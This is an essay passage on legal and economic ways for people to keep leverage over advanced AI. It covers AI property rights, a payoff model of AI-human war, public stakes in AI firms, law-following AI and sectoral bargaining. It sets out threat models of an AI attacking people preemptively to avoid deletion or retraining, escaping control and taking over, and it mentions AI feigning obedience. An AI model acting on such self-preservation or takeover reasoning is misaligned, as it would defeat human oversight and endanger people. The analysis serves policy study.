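Critics of Hanson objected that law was only second best. According to *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an AI that wanted people to have what they value would in principle do far more for them than one that only traded with them. A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested trying to give AI human values and keeping the law as a fallback, which seems sensible. Another reader pointed out that people own most of the world's land and could rent some of it to AIs.

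However, many people own no land, and the poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5 percent of household wealth, so property law would protect very little for them. Hanson concedes in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, that even under a peaceful legal order, people might have to worry about richer parties outbidding them.

### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, make contracts and sue, but they rely on the value of trade. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people but have different goals. Under current law, a company owns such an AI and can delete or retrain it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to disable people first, and people who foresaw that would have a reason to attack before it did.

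Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for AI, nothing for people |
| AI leaves people alone | 5,000 for people, nothing for AI | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

A law against deleting AIs or changing their goals may not prevent an attack, depending on the payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people still make the AI work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI obeys, because attacking would bring it only 1,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. Keeping it obedient would take more than 1,000, leaving people with less than the 3,000 they could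 get by leaving it alone, but if they did leave it alone, it would attack.

The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in its treatment would leave people worse off, and they could gain by reversing those improvements later. An agreement not to attack would be no more credible, because the loser of a war could not take the winner to court for breaking the agreement.

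Courts can enforce small trades, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other did not deliver. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore think a right to trade is more credible than a promise of good treatment, because people get richer by honouring that right.

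### How much trade would keep the peace

In this model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how much it has already earned. A real attacker would presumably keep its earlier profits, so only future trades would give it a reason not to attack. An AI that had traded peacefully for decades could still attack once it expected to no longer need people.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. But discounting also requires the trades to come quickly enough. If the AI values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's, gains of 500 a year for ever are worth only 5,000 today. Trade therefore has to bring in more than 500 a year, or 167 trades, however long it lasts. For yearly gains g, a prize W from attacking and a discount factor δ, peace pays only if

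g > (1 − δ)W

A richer world raises W, because there is more to seize. If W triples to 15,000, trade has to be worth more than 1,500 a year. As AI becomes better able to do without people, g falls. If people could see that trade was about to lose its value, they would have the same reason to strike early as Fearon's declining states.

Even when trade is valuable enough for both sides to prefer peace, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and argue that legal rights would help by showing each side that the other intends to trade.

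### AIs too powerful to need a bargain

The destruction a war would cause also protects people. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40 percent of the total to each side, so both would prefer an even split. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent and the war would destroy only 5 percent, the AI can expect 85.5 percent from fighting, so it will leave people at most 14.5 percent.

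Trade could still give a powerful AI a reason to keep the peace, depending on what it was short of. If it lacked chips, it might hire people to maintain its servers, since people can live without advanced chips. If it lacked energy, it would compete with them for something they need. Salib and Goldstein say that if an AI could defeat humans almost without loss and had no use for their labour, humans would die whether or not they granted it rights.

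The worst outcome of giving AIs rights would be to delay a war that people might have won until an AI had used its earnings to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they would have no right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Courts could fine an AI that owned property for violating these limits, whereas an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. The fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet caused harm.

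They also suggest preparing a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI much more than people. Measures like this would prolong people's leverage but not replace it. Regulators would have to catch violations by AIs at least as clever as themselves, and the threat to chip production would lose its force if AI could rebuild the factories.

### When to grant the rights

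Salib and Goldstein would grant these rights before AIs become a serious threat, and perhaps as soon as AIs can use them sensibly. While people can still make AI work for nothing, sharing the gains is a sacrifice that shows they mean to cooperate. If people waited until AI was dangerous, the same offer would seem motivated by fear.

Proponents of offering AIs rights early say the best objection they can think of is that people might be unable to withdraw those rights later. They reply that people would unite to revoke the rights if AIs attempted a takeover. That may be true, but it makes the early offer less convincing to the AIs, who would know that people could cancel their rights and that people would also decide what counted as an attempted takeover.

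Somebody would also have to pay to train AIs that keep their wages. Filan raised this with Salib in AXRP's *44* (2025), and Assadi remembers him asking whether the proposal was secretly a plan to pause AI. If an AI cost 100 to train and earned 50 a year, a developer entitled to a tenth of its earnings would need twenty years to recover the cost, and newer AIs would have replaced it long before then.

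Assadi suggested that developers would train AIs to want to hand over their wages, which would reward companies for learning to control what AIs want. Filan objected that a company able to do that could train an AI to do anything the company liked, so people would hardly need property law to protect them. Assadi answered that early AIs may be easy to align but later generations could drift from their values, and that property rights would matter more as alignment weakened.

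Neither proposal helps much if AI does what its owners want. The owners would control any property the AI held, and other people would need protection from the owners.

### Public stakes in AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time tax in stock to a federal fund, according to his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI operations. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. Companies that reach that level later would also have to hand over half their stock (Quartz, 2026).

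Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners could use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. At the fund's estimated value of $7 trillion, a 5 percent dividend would pay $350 billion a year, or slightly over $1,000 per person. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public has a claim to this wealth because companies built AI on humanity's collective knowledge.

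President Donald Trump also proposed a public stake. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House had not said how large the stake should be or how it would be used. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Vice-President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

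Newsday reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was also interested in a public stake. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested that each large company give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of its value every year. The fund would also tax private land and pay every adult citizen. If nobody sold the shares, the public would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after 28.

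| Plan | What the public would get | Who would hold it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders's bill | Half the stock of large AI companies | A federal fund | Introduced in June 2026 with no other official cosponsors |
| Trump's proposal | A stake of unstated size | A national fund or children's accounts | No published terms by June 2026 |
| Altman's suggestion | 2.5 percent of large companies a year, and a land tax | A national fund that pays out to adults | An essay from 2021 |

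Sanders's bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, and he would then have to reintroduce it.

The size of the transfer could discourage investment. Suppose investors could put 100 into a new company that they expect to be worth 180 when it reaches the revenue limit. After the company gave up half its stock, they would have 90, less than they put in, so they would invest elsewhere or keep the company below the limit. Altman's yearly tax would take less at first, but investors would expect to lose more each year. Companies would probably also challenge Sanders's tax in court as a seizure of property without compensation.

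Another objection is that the government, as half-owner, would profit when AI companies replaced workers and could come to rely on that income instead of taxes. Drago and Laine fear this kind of government. A fixed dividend would pass some of the money on to people but would not make the government need their work.

### What a later government or owner could take back

A later Congress could repeal Sanders's law, sell the shares or stop the dividend with an ordinary majority and the president's signature. Alaska, which Sanders's office offers as a model, shows that protecting the fund may not protect the dividend. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to stop politicians from spending the capital of the state's oil fund, but the yearly dividend to residents depends on ordinary law. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to roughly $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld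 the cut.

Alaskan politicians have argued about the size of the dividend ever since, but they have kept paying it because its recipients can vote. Sanders's dividend would have even more defenders, but their votes would protect it only while elections still decided what the government did. A government with an automated army might not need to win elections.

Shares in personal accounts would be harder to take back, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. But people could sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many poor people sold their vouchers cheaply. An account that forbade sales would prevent this, although people who needed money immediately might resent the rule.

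OpenAI has already replaced one such promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company and the right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. This may prove a good exchange for the public, but the public had no vote on it and had to rely on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated conditions before allowing the change.

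Public ownership would give people income even if no one wanted their labour, which is a clear advantage over the trade that Salib and Goldstein describe. But it would still be only a legal claim, so even half the votes would give a shareholder no power if AI or the people controlling it stopped obeying courts.

### Training AI to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose training AI to obey the law. In high-stakes settings, especially in government, AI agents would serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Nobody would have to translate statutes into computer code, because AI can already read and reason about ordinary legal language.

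AI agents could then refuse an illegal order, as soldiers and police officers sometimes do. Salib and Goldstein point out that O'Keefe and his coauthors want AIs to be internally motivated to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein would add outside penalties such as fines.

The proposal looks much like alignment under another name. A reader made a similar objection to Hanson on Overcoming Bias in 2009, asking why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other good values too. The objection is right on the technical side, because developers would need to instil a lasting motive and check that the AI was not merely pretending to have it, which is the problem alignment researchers already face.

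The law has an advantage as a target, however, because people with very different values have already agreed on ways to write it and settle disputes about it. Legislatures make law in public, and courts can rule on doubtful cases, whereas a company that trains an AI to be good must decide for itself what "good" means.

But an AI that obeys the law will also obey a law that removes people's protections. An AI official trained to follow the law would have carried out Zimbabwe's 2005 amendment on the seized farms. Training AI to enforce constitutional rights would protect people only as well as the constitution does, and only against governments that cannot change it.

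If the training worked, people would not need leverage over AI, but they would still need some over whoever trained it. A government that wanted obedient soldiers could order a version without the restriction. Independent inspectors could check that a model has the restriction before allowing it into use, but only if the government let them see the model. If AI later designs its own successors, it will also have to be disposed to make them respect the law.

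### Industry-wide bargaining over AI

Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and employers do not have to bargain over AI with workers who have no union. Even unions can't demand bargaining over every decision. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a company closing part of its business for economic reasons had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but not over the closure itself.

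*Clean Slate for Worker Power*, a 2020 report from a Harvard Law School project led by Sharon Block and Benjamin Sachs, proposed bargaining for whole industries, known as sectoral bargaining, and expanding the list of subjects employers must negotiate. Industry-wide agreements would cover workers without a union, most of whom have no contract like those of the dockworkers or screenwriters. They would also stop employers from undercutting one another. If one delivery company promises displaced workers severance that adds 5 percent to its costs, a rival that promises nothing can take its customers, unless an agreement requires both to pay.

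German law gives elected works councils broader rights, but it does not let them forbid an employer to replace its workers. They can hold up software that monitors employees until they reach agreement with the employer or an arbitration board decides. Since 2021 they have also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. They can delay a large round of layoffs and usually insist on compensation.

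Some American states have begun trying industry-wide arrangements. California has a council that can raise wages across large fast-food chains, though the law creating it expires at the start of 2029. In November 2024 Massachusetts voters approved a law that lets drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft unionise and bargain across the industry. A union needs signatures from a quarter of active drivers to represent all of them.

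The Massachusetts drivers could lose their leverage quickly if driverless cars spread, because a strike would not stop those cars. A company that never employed drivers would also have nobody to bargain with. Drivers could ask for a charge on every driverless trip. Revenue from the charge would grow as the cars replaced them, as it did with the dockworkers' container royalty. They would have to win the charge while the companies still needed them, and they would probably need the state to write it into law, because a contract would come up for renewal after most of them had been replaced.
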